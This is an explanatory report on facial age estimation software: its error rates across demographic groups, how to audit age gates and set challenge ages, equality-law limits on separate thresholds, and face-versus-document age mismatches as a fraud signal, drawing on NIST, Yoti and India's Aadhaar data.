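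4. Confirm that the fallback can carry them. The business needs to know how many checks will arrive in the busiest hour, how many need a member of staff, and how many customers have nothing to show. Suppose that one fallback check in ten takes five minutes of staff time. At a challenge age of 25, the 29,300 checks in the example would need about 240 hours of work. If the business can't provide that, it should buy more accurate software or add another kind of check. Lowering the challenge age would also shorten the queue, but only by letting in more children than the business decided it could accept in step 1.

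5. Repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the software or the audience changes. A new version may overestimate teenagers' ages by a different amount, even if its mean absolute error has improved. The old challenge age could then let in too many 17-year-olds, or stop thousands of adults for no benefit.

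## Measuring how error rates differ between groups

Age estimation software makes different mistakes on different groups. At an age gate, the direction of the mistakes determines who is harmed. If the software overestimates ages in a group, more children from that group get in and fewer adults have to prove their age. If it underestimates them, the gate keeps out more children but also stops more adults.

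### Why a single bias score is not enough

Suppose three groups use a gate with a challenge age of 25, and the software has an MAE of 3.0 years for each of them. The normal-error formula gives these results:

| Group | 17-year-olds who pass | 28-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated two years too old on average | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Estimated two years too young on average | 0.07% | 37.5% |
| No bias, but more scattered errors | 1.7% | 21% |

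Children in the top row get in about 40 times as often as those in the middle row, while adults in the middle row fail almost seven times as often as those in the top row. A supplier that compared only the MAEs would report no difference between the groups. A group can also have fairly high rates of both errors if the software is less precise for its members, as in the bottom row.

The direction of the error can also change with age. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for cognitec-000 on application photos, West African women and girls have the highest average error of any group at every age from 14 to 21. From 40 to 45, they have the lowest, meaning the software underestimates their ages more than anyone else's. Averaging over all ages would cancel out much of this difference and make the software look fairer than it is.

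NIST summarises the differences between groups with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. The algorithm hzailu-001 has the best score, 0.13, for false accepts among 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, but it lets in at least a third of the 17-year-olds in every group and two-thirds in some. Regula-000 scores much worse, at 0.59, but lets in no more than 9% of any group.

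The coefficient measures relative differences, which can be large even when errors are rare. Biometric Update's *Increasing adoption forces facial age estimation to retread familiar debates* reports that the most accurate developers in NIST's August 2025 update tended to have smaller differences between groups. The absolute gaps fit that pattern, since regula-000's best and worst groups are 9 percentage points apart, compared with 78 for neurotechnology-000. A buyer needs the actual rates for each group, because neither a ratio nor a gap shows how many people are affected.

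### False accepts by sex and region of birth

The table shows the share of 17-year-olds in each of NIST's twelve groups who passed at a challenge age of 25 on application photos, with NIST's 95% margins of error.

| Region of birth | regula-000, girls | regula-000, boys | dermalog-002, girls | dermalog-002, boys | neurotechnology-000, girls | neurotechnology-000, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
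| East Africa | 7% ± 2 | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 11% ± 3 | 7% ± 3 | 39% ± 5 | 76% ± 4 |
| West Africa | 9% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 | 14% ± 3 | 5% ± 2 | 64% ± 5 | 84% ± 4 |
| East Asia | 1.3% ± 0.5 | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 29% ± 2 | 5.4% ± 1 | 24% ± 2 | 36% ± 2 |
| South-East Asia | 2% ± 1 | 1.1% ± 0.8 | 30% ± 5 | 8% ± 3 | 21% ± 4 | 28% ± 4 |
| South Asia | 3% ± 1 | 0.7% ± 0.5 | 26% ± 3 | 9% ± 2 | 13% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 2% ± 1 | 0% | 31% ± 5 | 6% ± 2 | 12% ± 3 | 6% ± 2 |

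Most of the algorithms show the same pattern as Regula's. Girls aged 14 to 17 pass more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms, and West African girls have the highest false accept rate at 17 with 25 of them. But Dermalog's algorithm wrongly accepts Eastern European girls most often, and Neurotechnology's wrongly accepts West African boys most often. NIST expects such variety because each developer trains on its own pictures, and software tends to do worse on groups that rarely appear in its training pictures.

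In 2020, Patrick Grother of NIST advised buyers of face recognition to "know your algorithm", arguing that the average disparity across many products means little. The advice also applies to age estimation, where even two versions from one supplier can differ. Neurotechnology's next version cut the error rate for West African boys from 84% to 10% but left the rate for East Asian boys almost unchanged, at 37%.

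An algorithm can have a low error rate overall but a high one for a particular group. Innovatrics-001 lets in 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average across the twelve groups, but 22% of West African girls. The average for roc-000 is 10.3%, below New York's limit of 15% for that age, but its rates for girls born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia are 22%, 18% and 17%.

The smallest figures in the table are uncertain. Regula's 0.3% for East African boys is probably one boy out of roughly 350. The group of Eastern European boys, whose rate is 0%, is about the same size, judging by the rates that a single error produces in it. NIST calculates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling the same results, so a group with no errors gets a margin of zero, even though its true rate could be almost 1%. The gap between the two groups of boys is therefore not evidence of a real difference, but the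 gap between East African girls and boys is far too large to be chance.

### False rejects of adults

NIST's appendix also gives pass rates by group for adults up to 34. The table below uses its results for youverse-000, from the Portuguese company Youverse, at a challenge age of 25. The results for 30-year-olds come from border photos, which are lower quality than the application photos used for 17-year-olds. The table can show patterns between groups, but the sizes of the two kinds of error aren't directly comparable.

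| Region of birth | Girls of 17 who pass | Women of 30 who fail | Boys of 17 who pass | Men of 30 who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 18% | 17% | 12% | 1% |
| West Africa | 24% | 17% | 17% | 1% |
| East Asia | 4% | 58% | 2% | 26% |
| South-East Asia | 4% | 57% | 2% | 19% |
| South Asia | 9% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| Eastern Europe | 13% | 21% | 3% | 7% |

The rows for East and South-East Asia are consistent with the software underestimating people's ages. Few of the teenagers get in, but more than half of the 30-year-old women fail, and 43% of East Asian women still fail at 34. West African males show the opposite pattern, with 17% of the boys getting in and hardly any of the men failing.

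In every region, girls pass more often than boys, and women fail more often than men. The software can't produce both differences just by overestimating all female ages or underestimating them all. Either its errors vary more for girls and women, or it overestimates girls' ages and underestimates women's.

Youverse's algorithm is one of the weaker ones on border photos, so a site with good software and good selfies should expect lower rates than these. They still show that a gate can have very low false accept rates for one group and yet inconvenience adults in that group far more than adults in another.

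Biometric Update reports that Entrust's Onfido algorithm had false reject rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men in NIST's May 2026 update, but the article doesn't give the challenge age. The 6.0% was a record low for women, so it is unlikely to be NIST's usual average over ages 18 to 71 at a challenge age of 25. On that measure, the algorithm from Viante, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had already stopped only 3.6% of all adults.

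If both rates use the same challenge age, Onfido's software stops men about twice as often as women, probably because it tends to estimate women as older. If so, it may also let in more girls than boys, and a buyer should ask how often it lets in each before treating 6.0% as a good result. Viante's software had a low false reject rate, but it let in 37% of 17-year-olds.

Yoti's white paper (2025) gives no false reject rates by sex or skin tone, but its MAEs suggest that the rates differ. For 27-year-olds, the MAE is 1.5 years for men with the lightest skin and 3.4 years for women with the darkest. If the estimates for both groups are unbiased, the normal-error formula predicts that 14% of those men and 32% of those women would fail at a challenge age of 25. Yoti could show the actual difference by publishing the real rates, which could be lower or higher than predicted depending on whether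 its system tends to overestimate or underestimate each group's ages.

### Region of birth or skin tone

NIST wants to measure differences by ethnicity, but its immigration photos are labelled with country of birth instead. It therefore uses photos of people born in 34 countries where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ancestry, and leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the UK, France and the United States. Its mugshots have race labels, but NIST considers those labels unreliable.

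NIST's regional groups are broad and leave many people out. NIST combines Nigeria's several large ethnic groups with each other and with those of seven other countries. None of the six regions includes Latin America, Western Europe or Australia, so a Black customer born in London doesn't belong to any of them. The West African results may be the closest guide to how accurately the software will estimate her age, but nobody has tested that.

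Yoti instead sorts its test pictures by skin tone, from 1 (lightest) to 3 (darkest). Its staff did most of the sorting by hand. Sorting by skin tone covers people wherever they were born and addresses a common worry about cameras and darker skin.

NIST rejected skin tone for its own tests, and specifically rejected the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how easily skin burns. Photos don't show skin colour reliably because lighting and camera settings change how it looks. NIST's main objection is that skin tone is only one of many features the software can use, along with the shape of the jaw, cheekbones, nose and eyelids. Both objections also apply to Yoti's three-point scale.

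A skin-tone scale could miss some of the differences in the Youverse results. At 30, 58% of East Asian women failed, compared with 21% of Eastern European women. Someone sorting pictures by skin tone might well put many women from both groups in the same light-skinned category, and an average for that category would hide the gap between them.

How a supplier presents its figures matters as much as how it chooses its groups. Yoti reports that its software correctly estimates 99.6% of 13- to 17-year-olds with the lightest skin as under 21, compared with 99.0% for the middle tone and 98.9% for the darkest, and describes this as "no discernible bias". The corresponding error rates are 0.4%, 1.0% and 1.1%, so the software wrongly estimates children with the darkest skin to be 21 or over almost three times as often as those with the lightest. All three rates are low, and Yoti doesn't say how many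 children of each tone it tested, but the company shouldn't dismiss a difference of that size.

Yoti's error rates on the same test are 0.7% for girls and 0.5% for boys. NIST found a much wider gap when it tested the version Yoti submitted that month. On application photos at a challenge age of 25, about 11% of 17-year-old girls passed, compared with 2% of boys the same age. Yoti's better pictures may narrow the gap, and averaging in results for younger children hides some of it. A site that many teenage girls try to enter should find out how much of the difference between the two tests each factor explains.

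Yoti accepts that its mean absolute error varies by skin tone and sex, but argues that a suitable threshold evens out the results and so avoids discrimination. That is a fair point about children, because a threshold far enough above the minimum age keeps nearly all of them out, whatever their group. But a higher threshold also stops more adults, and those whose ages the software underestimates will keep failing for years after others their age have begun to pass.

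### The dispute over Indigenous Australians

Indigenous Australians appear in neither NIST's regions nor Yoti's categories, but the Australian trial did consider them. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), Indigenous people are under-represented in suppliers' training data. The suppliers acknowledged the gap and promised fairness audits and more varied data. The report also found that some systems were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users and for "female-presenting individuals" close to an age limit.

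According to Biometric Update, The Guardian argued in September 2025 that the report played down these problems. The newspaper noted that the trial had found lower average accuracy for Indigenous Australians. It also suggested that too few of them may have taken part in a mystery-shopper exercise that revealed high error rates.

The Scheme concluded that age estimation did not appear to affect any group adversely, despite some disparities. This finding came from the trial and was not a reply to the Guardian's criticism, so it doesn't answer the point about the mystery shoppers.

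Both positions could be true, because software can be less accurate for a group without changing many decisions, for example if most of the people tested were far from the age limit. But to support the Scheme's conclusion, the trial would need error rates at a particular threshold, for enough Indigenous people just below and just above it. If one in 25 of the trial's 2,000 or so facial tests per supplier was on an Indigenous person, each supplier's result would be based on about 80 tests, with perhaps a handful at age 17. The Guardian's criticism therefore seems justified on the main point, because a trial with so few tests of Indigenous people could easily find no evidence of harm even if there were a serious problem.

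### People whom the averages hide

Some groups are too small to affect any average, even one for a single sex and region of birth. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial tools, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai, on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. They knew the ages of only 130 people in the first group, 88 of whom were 20 or older.

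The table shows how many adults each tool placed in an age range below 20.

| True age | Tool | With Down syndrome | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | Clarifai | 17 of 51 | 2 of 25 |
| 20 to 29 | Amazon | 15 of 51 | 3 of 25 |
| 30 to 49 | Clarifai | 5 of 35 | 0 of 51 |
| 30 to 49 | Amazon | 3 of 35 | 1 of 48 |

Clarifai placed two people in their thirties with Down syndrome in the 3-to-9 age range, and Amazon's tool placed one there. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of people placed in the correct age range, did not reveal these errors. By that measure, Amazon's tool was more accurate for people with Down syndrome (52%) than for the others (45%).

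The study is small, and the gap for Amazon's tool among people in their twenties could partly be chance. The pictures came from web searches and stock-photo sites, and the people in the comparison group were famous, so make-up or surgery may have affected the results. The researchers presented the work at a 2023 conference, so the tools are at least three years old, and neither was a dedicated age gate. The study can't give error rates for today's products, but it is a good reason to ask suppliers for them.

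Lowering the challenge age by a year or two would not help a 35-year-old whose age the software estimates as 8. She needs another way to prove her age, and an outright block like the one in iDenfy's three-zone flow would shut her out.

There is even less evidence about people with facial differences, such as scars, burns or conditions that affect the shape of the face. Yoti says its research found only a minor effect from facial disfigurement, but gives no figures and doesn't say how many people it tested or with what conditions. An average might also mean little, because "disfigurement" covers such different conditions. A burn that smooths the skin and a condition that makes it sag could push age estimates in opposite directions.

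Neither NIST nor Yoti reports error rates for transgender people. NIST's records list everyone as male or female, and Yoti takes a person's gender from their identity document. A transgender woman's result may therefore count towards the men's average or the women's, depending on how she is recorded. Because many algorithms make different errors for men and women, her error could differ from both averages. Yoti consults two organisations that represent transgender and other LGBTQ people, which may help it design a more considerate service but doesn't measure error rates. Software that also compares a person's estimated gender with the gender on their document, as Regula's does, could separately flag honest transgender customers.

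### How to audit a system

An audit should compare the decisions the system makes, at the challenge age it really uses. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results. They should reflect the people who use the service, and include combinations such as women of a particular ethnicity, since separate averages for sex and ethnicity would hide the results for West African girls. Test volunteers should describe themselves, because guessing ethnicity or disability from a face introduces another source of error.

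2. Recruit people close to the decision. For a legal age of 18 and a challenge age of 25, the most useful are 17-year-olds and adults from 25 to about 34. A sample full of 10-year-olds and 50-year-olds will make almost any system look fair, because nearly all of them will get the right result.

3. Reproduce the real check, as when setting the challenge age, because poor pictures can change the gap between groups. NIST found that yoti-002 let in 0.9% of boys and 6.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 on application photos, but 6.7% and 19.6% on border photos. The gap in percentage points more than doubled, while the ratio between the sexes fell from seven to three.

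4. Report false accepts and false rejects separately for each group, with margins of error. People for whom the software returns no age should appear in the results too. MAE and signed errors can help explain a difference, but they can't show whether it matters at the gate.

5. Follow everyone who fails through the fallback check. Two groups might fail the estimate equally often, but if one is less likely to have a passport, more of its adults will never get in.

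6. Decide in advance what difference would require action, and repeat the audit for every new version of the software.

The number of people needed is larger than most businesses would guess. Suppose 2% of 17-year-olds in one group pass, and the auditor wants to know whether the rate in another group is twice as high. A standard formula gives the number of people to test in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

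Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.02 and 0.04. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The result is about 1,140 people in each group, so twelve groups would require almost 14,000 people aged 17.

NIST's smallest group at that age has 316 people, all boys born in West Africa. With two groups of that size, the second rate would have to be about 6.5% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" between small groups may have tested too few people. An auditor who compares many groups can also find differences that aren't real. Twelve groups make 66 pairs, and if all were compared at the 5% level, about three would appear to differ by chance alone.

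Few businesses can recruit thousands of teenagers, but a smaller test of signed errors can show which groups to examine further. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3.13 years, as in the earlier examples, about 155 people per group are enough to detect a one-year difference in bias. The business can then pay for a larger test of the groups that seem most at risk, or ask the supplier or certifier to run it. Merging groups makes recruitment easier but can hide the differences the audit is meant to find, so it should be a last resort.

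### Should each group have its own challenge age?

If software lets in girls more often than boys, a business could in principle set a higher challenge age for women. In NIST's results for regula-000, a challenge age of 25 lets in 0.3% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 1.2% of girls the same age. Raising the challenge age to 28 for women only would bring the girls' rate down to 0.3% as well.

The case for separate thresholds for males and females is that a common threshold already treats them differently, since it gives girls less protection than boys, and the business knows this. Separate thresholds would protect girls and boys equally without sending any more men to a second check.

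But many women aged 25 to 27 would then have to show a document when men of the same age would not, because the software makes mistakes about teenage girls. Equalising false rejects instead might require moving the thresholds in a different direction. No pair of thresholds can be relied on to equalise both kinds of error, particularly when the software is less precise for one group.

Separate thresholds would also be hard to apply, because the site's operator would have to establish each visitor's group first. If the operator asked, a 17-year-old girl could say she was a boy. Software that estimated the group from her face would make further mistakes, most likely about transgender people and people of mixed ancestry. Thresholds based on ethnicity would be worse still, because the operator would have to collect data on racial or ethnic origin, which is special category data in the UK, from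 people who only wanted to prove their age.

Equality law is a further obstacle to separate thresholds. Under Great Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of their sex or race is direct discrimination, and a business generally can't defend it by showing that the policy makes sense on average. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics. Although that case was about insurance, it suggests that courts would be sceptical of a statistical argument for separate thresholds in age checks.

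A single threshold can also be unlawful. The Equality Act covers indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The business then has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim, but whether the gate is proportionate could well depend on whether the business had looked for software with smaller differences in error rates between groups, and on how easily the adults it stopped could get in another way. A business that has never audited its system would struggle to show that its gate is proportionate.

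The Act treats disability differently, because it requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and allows providers to treat them more favourably. A site can therefore let anyone skip the selfie and use another check, without asking for a diagnosis. This would help the 35-year-old with Down syndrome far more than a special threshold would.

For sex and ethnicity, it is usually better to set one challenge age for everyone, high enough to protect the children whom the software most often takes for adults. With regula-000, that might mean 28 instead of 25. In the earlier example with 100,000 young adult visitors, the change would stop about 10,300 more of them, so a business has a strong financial reason to look for software that treats groups more evenly. Suppliers can also reduce the differences by training on more pictures of the groups their software misjudges.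 Yoti says it has prioritized reducing bias since 2021, even where this may make the software less accurate overall.

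## Using a mismatch between face and document as a fraud signal

A customer whose face looks much older or younger than the date of birth on their passport implies may be an impostor, but it is usually more likely that the software has misjudged an honest person's age, because fraud is rare and large errors are fairly common. How much more likely depends on how often the software flags honest people. The best public evidence on that rate comes from India's national identity programme.

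### The Aadhaar study

Aadhaar holds about 1.5 billion identities, and in 2024–25 it handled 22.4 million new enrolments and 283 million updates. An operator photographs each applicant, scans their fingerprints and irises, and enters their date of birth. Athar and colleagues, most of whom work for the authority that runs Aadhaar, built software called SwinAge to compare the photo with that date. Their September 2026 study used 1.75 million photos of 716,846 people. They trained SwinAge on 1.45 million of the photos and tested it on 283,515 photos of people who were not in the training data. Its mean absolute error on the test photos was 2.94 years.

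They concentrated on three ages at which people can gain from a false date of birth. Children under 5 enrol with only a photo, so an older child passed off as a 4-year-old avoids the fingerprint and iris scans. At 18, people can vote, drive and take certain jobs. At 60, they can claim an old-age pension, and a national audit found 57,394 people under 60 who were receiving one. The audit counted improper payments, so it doesn't show how many people have a false date of birth in Aadhaar.

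SwinAge only flags cases for an operator to review. Enrolment goes ahead in the meantime, and nobody loses a benefit because of a flag alone. The study ran the software on stored photos, so its results show how many people SwinAge would flag, but not how many of them reviewers would have found to be lying.

### Flagging people who cross a threshold

SwinAge's main rule flags anyone whose declared and estimated ages fall on opposite sides of 5, 18 or 60. The exact form flags a woman who says she is 61 if the software estimates her age at 59. A more lenient form adds a decision band, a margin on each side of the threshold within which an estimate does not trigger a flag. With a six-year band, the software flags her only if its estimate is below 54.

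The researchers use two widths for the band, a tenth of the threshold age and the narrowest width that keeps false accepts to 1%. A false accept is someone whose recorded age makes them ineligible for the benefit but whom the software confidently places on the eligible side of the threshold. The table shows how many people with a true claim the rule would flag, if the recorded ages are correct.

| Claim | Exact rule | Band of a tenth | Band for 1% false accepts |
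|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 4.95% | 2.13% (0.5 years) | 3.00% (0.3 years) |
| 18 or over | 2.35% | 0.78% (1.8 years) | 0.38% (2.9 years) |
| 60 or over | 21.39% | 3.59% (6 years) | 11.04% (2.7 years) |

Out of 1,000 genuine seniors, the exact rule would flag 214, the 2.7-year band 110 and the six-year band 36. False flags are this common at 60 because the software tends to underestimate older people's ages. The researchers chose the 2.7-year band from the test results, and they warn that a band chosen this way shows the best result a live system could achieve.

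A wider band also misses more false claims. Suppose a 57-year-old man says he is 60 to get a pension. With the study's MAE of 3.76 years for people aged 55 to 65, the normal-error formula gives these chances of catching him:

| Rule at 60 | Genuine seniors flagged | 57-year-olds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21% | 74% |
| 2.7-year band | 11% | 53% |
| Six-year band | 4% | 26% |

The last column assumes no bias. Since the software tends to underestimate ages around 60, it would probably catch somewhat more of these men. But a pension office would still have to choose between flagging a fifth of its honest applicants and letting through most of the people who are a few years too young.

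The study's false accept rates look far better than this. With the six-year band, SwinAge estimates only 0.17% of people under 60 to be 66 or older. But that average includes children and young adults, who could never pass for 60, and people whose estimates fall inside the band don't count as false accepts. If the software correctly estimates the man's age at 57, he falls inside the band, so the software doesn't flag him and the study doesn't count him as a false accept.

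The rule also flags people who cross the threshold in the direction that gains them nothing, such as a woman who says she is 58 and looks 67. An office looking only for pension fraud could ignore these flags and save its reviewers some work.

### Flagging a large gap at any age

An age threshold doesn't help a bank much, because a thief can steal a passport from someone of any age. A bank is more likely to limit the gap between the estimated age and the age on the document. Athar and colleagues counted how many of their 283,515 test photos would exceed each of three such limits. The last column shows what a normal curve with the same MAE would predict.

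| Gap between declared and estimated age | Photos | Share | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 years | 55,214 | 19.5% | 17% |
| More than 10 years | 4,126 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| More than 15 years | 629 | 0.2% | 0.005% |

The curve is nearly right at five years, but it predicts less than half the real number at ten years and about a fiftieth at 15. A bank that estimated its number of flags from the MAE alone would have too few reviewers.

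The mix of ages explains many of the additional large gaps, so they aren't necessarily a sign of fraud. The software's MAE is around 4 years for people over 45. If a third of the test photos had an MAE of 4 years and none of the other estimates were more than ten years out, a normal curve would put 1.5% of all the photos beyond ten years, which equals the measured rate. It would put 0.09% beyond 15 years, a little under half of what the researchers found. Bad photos, typing errors and false dates could all have contributed to the remainder.

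A single limit therefore flags honest people at very different rates depending on their age. If the estimation errors follow a normal curve, a ten-year limit would flag about 3.4% of honest people aged 55 to 65, including the 61-year-old woman whose age the bank's software estimated as 48. It would flag only about one in 8,000 of those aged 15 to 20.

A bank could even this out by varying the limit by age. To flag 1.5% of each group, it would need a limit of about 6 years for people aged 15 to 20 and 11.5 years for people aged 55 to 65. SwinAge also underestimates the age of people over 60 by about two years on average, and the bank could correct for that. The woman's 13-year gap would then count as about 11, and the bank would not flag her.

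### Why most flags are wrong

The share of flags that are correct, called the precision, depends on how many applicants are lying. Suppose a million people apply to a bank, 1,000 of them (0.1%) misstate their age, and a ten-year limit catches 600 of those 1,000. If the limit also flags honest applicants at the 1.5% rate in the Indian test, it will flag about 15,000 of the other 999,000.

precision = 600 ÷ (600 + 15,000) ≈ 4%

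About 24 of every 25 flagged customers would be honest. The reviewers would still miss 400 of the people who were lying.

Educated Guesswork does the same calculation for a COVID test that is wrong for 5% of infected people and 5% of healthy people. If 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, the test gives 140 positive results, of which 95 (68%) are correct. The ten-year limit wrongly flags honest people less often than the test wrongly flags healthy ones, but its precision is much lower because false ages in the example are a hundred times rarer than the disease.

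The next table varies both assumptions and keeps the 1.5% rate for honest people.

| Applicants who misstate their age | Limit catches 30% | Limit catches 60% | Limit catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 29% | 38% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 68% | 76% |

The base rate of misstated ages affects a flag's reliability much more than the catch rate does. At a catch rate of 60%, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if at least 2.4% of applicants are misstating their age. The rate might be that high during an organised attack on a bank, but that would be very high for ordinary customers.

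A 60% catch rate is also optimistic for many kinds of fraud. If errors are normally distributed with SwinAge's overall MAE, a ten-year limit would flag only 3% of people who misstate their age by three years, 9% of those who misstate it by five, half of those who misstate it by ten and 91% of those who misstate it by 15. For a stolen passport, the misstatement is the age difference between the thief and the owner, so the catch rate falls if thieves choose victims close to their own age.

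Changing the limit doesn't remove the problem. A five-year limit that caught 800 of the 1,000 liars would also flag about 195,000 honest people, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Compared with the ten-year limit, the bank would falsely accuse about 900 more people for each extra liar it caught. A 15-year limit that caught 400 would flag about 2,200 honest people, and 15% of its flags would be correct. The catch rates are again assumptions, but a wide limit clearly flags fewer honest customers and makes less work for staff.

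A real bank's rate could be higher or lower than 1.5%. The researchers balanced their test photos by age, so the set contains many small children, who rarely open bank accounts and whose ages the software rarely gets badly wrong. If all the bank's applicants were aged 55 to 65, the limit would flag about 34,000 honest people per million, and the precision would fall below 2%. The rate could be lower if the bank's software were better than SwinAge or its selfies were clearer than the test photos.

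No bank or supplier appears to publish its own false-flag rate for age mismatches. Incode advertises its age discrepancy check with MAEs for ages 13 to 24, which are of little help in predicting whether a 61-year-old will be wrongly flagged. Regula says its software flags a document when the face and the dates "do not reasonably align", but doesn't give a number of years. Suppliers can publish such figures. Innovatrics' *Technical Documentation 1.64.0* gives a false rejection rate of around 4% for a different check, which looks for a finger or other object covering the document photo. A bank should ask for the equivalent rate for the age comparison, at the limit the bank uses and for each age group.

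### When the records may be wrong

The dates of birth in the Indian test came from the same records that SwinAge is supposed to check. A 13-year gap could therefore mean that the software was wrong, that an operator mistyped the year or that the applicant lied. The study has no independent evidence to tell these apart.

This affects the precision calculation, because some of the 4,126 people beyond the ten-year limit may have had false dates. The effect is large only where false dates are common. If 0.1% of the records were false and the limit caught 60% of those, about 170 of the flags would be correct, and the share of honest people flagged would fall only from 1.5% to 1.4%. If 1% were false, about 1,700 of the flags would be correct, and the share would fall to 0.9%. The precision at that base rate would be 41% instead of the 29% in the table.

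SwinAge was also trained on these records, which is harder to correct for. Athar and colleagues caution that a model trained on declared birth dates learns to reproduce them, and that its measured accuracy is its agreement with the records. If officials in one district had for years recorded 52-year-olds as 60 to let them draw pensions, the software could learn that people who look like that are 60. It could then accept the next false claim from the district, and might flag an honest 52-year-old there.

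The training method gives less and less weight to records whose listed age is far from the software's own estimate. That limits the damage from scattered typing errors, but it helps less if many records are wrong in the same direction. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for each source of birth dates. They also suggest comparing a resident's records over time, since someone listed as 30 in 2015 shouldn't be listed as 50 in 2025.

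A bank can rely more on birth dates taken from passports, because the issuing office has normally checked them. Dates that customers typed in themselves would have the same weakness as Aadhaar's.

### What an age gap misses and what face matching adds

An age comparison misses an impostor who is about as old as the document's owner. A face match will usually catch that impostor, unless the two people also look alike.

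Suppliers treat a failed face match as strong evidence of fraud. Veriff may decline a customer who doesn't appear to match the document photo, according to its *Granular reason codes*. Socure, a US identity verification company, found that biometric fraud made up 30% of the fraudulent attempts it saw, and that half of this was a mismatch between the selfie and the document photo, according to Biometric Update's *Socure releases inaugural document and biometric identity fraud report*. These mismatches are between faces, so the figures don't show how many fraudulent attempts an age comparison would have found.

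Substituted photos are a weakness of both checks, and Athar and colleagues list them among the frauds that SwinAge doesn't catch. Aadhaar relies instead on comparing each applicant's biometrics with those of people already enrolled. A bank has no such database of the whole population, so it depends on tampering checks or the passport's chip.

A face match can also settle who made an application when the customer and the bank disagree. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, considered a case in which Starling Bank had received an altered utility bill. The ombudsman service gave weight to a video of the customer that matched his passport photo, and concluded that he had probably taken part in the application. The match counted against him, but one would help the 61-year-old woman because it would link her to a passport that gives her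 true age.

### When the signal is worth having

The best argument for a mismatch flag is that it helps a small number of reviewers find more false ages. In the example with a million applicants, reviewing the 15,600 flagged customers would uncover 600 false ages, compared with about 16 if the same number were chosen at random. The flagged cases would take about 1,300 hours to review at five minutes each, or a little over two hours for each false age. A bank might well think that worthwhile if one successful impostor can cost it thousands of pounds.

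The comparison takes little computing time and uses a selfie and date of birth that the bank already has. SwinAge processes 187 photos a second on a single graphics card, so a million photos would take about an hour and a half.

Some flags also reveal honest mistakes that are worth correcting. Athar and colleagues mention operators who swap two digits or misread a handwritten document. An 18-year-old recorded as 81 would have trouble for years, and an age comparison would almost certainly detect the error.

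A third use is to look for operators or centres with unusually many large gaps, which might indicate carelessness or collusion. Aadhaar could do this by logging the gap for every enrolment, and no individual flag would have to be right. An operator who enrols 1,000 people should have about 15 gaps of more than ten years, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 25. An operator with 40 may deserve an audit, unless most of the people she enrolled were aged 55 to 65, in which case the normal curve predicts 34 and 40 would be unremarkable. It is therefore fairer to compare operators who enrol people of similar ages.

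The main argument against the signal is that it wrongly flags honest customers, about 25 for every liar it catches in the example. These false flags fall mostly on older people, and probably more on women than on men. SwinAge's MAE is 3.10 years for women and 2.79 for men. If errors followed a normal curve, this small difference would mean that a ten-year limit flagged 1.0% of women and 0.4% of men. The real ratio is probably smaller, because both sexes have more large errors than the curve predicts.

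The same people also tend to get flagged again, because a second bank may well use similar software that makes the same mistake. The two banks might take the second flag as confirmation that something is wrong, but it is useful evidence only if it comes from a different kind of check.

The signal is worth using to decide which files a person should look at first, but it is far too weak to justify turning anyone away. Regula, one of the companies that sell it, gives a similar warning about age estimates in general, writing in *Age verification in IDV* that "age estimation is not proof".

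### From a flag to a fraud record

Banks have for years been able to buy software that makes this comparison. In 2020, Biometric Update's *Biometric digital onboarding technology now ready for all challenges, Innovatrics says* described software that compared a new customer's estimated age with their identity document and passed the result to a bank's risk system. Socure also looks for age discrepancies when existing customers return to verify themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Socure launches selfie biometric reverification to DocV product*. A flag's effect on the customer depends on how the business has set up the system, and there are four main stages.

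**Review** is the usual first step when the face and document don't match. Synctera's *Verification response codes*, a list from a US company that provides banking software, assigns "review" when the age on the document doesn't fit the selfie. It does the same when the date of birth differs between the application and the document, but an expired document leads to rejection. This seems sensible, because an age estimate is less certain than an expiry date. A review delays the customer and may involve a request for more documents.

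Some businesses refuse applicants over a mismatch. *Reasons validations are rejected*, from the digital certificate issuer DigiCert, lists a mismatch between the age, height or eye colour on the document and the person in the selfie. Innovatrics lets each client set its own limits for review and rejection, and its system rejects the customer if any single factor results in a rejection. If a client included the age gap among those factors and set a rejection limit of ten years, the software would refuse the 61-year-old woman even with a perfect face match. A client can avoid this by setting only a review limit for age.

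A refused customer may have few grounds to challenge the decision, because a bank is generally free to choose its customers. When Cynergy Bank turned down a man after asking him for photo ID, an investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that the bank didn't have to accept his application. EU law can require a bank to refuse a customer if an unresolved flag prevents it from completing its checks.

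FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, issued an alert about criminals who use AI to make fake identity documents. One red flag in the alert is a date of birth that suggests the customer is much older or younger than they look in their photo. FinCEN asks banks to cite the alert when they file a suspicious-activity report on such a case.

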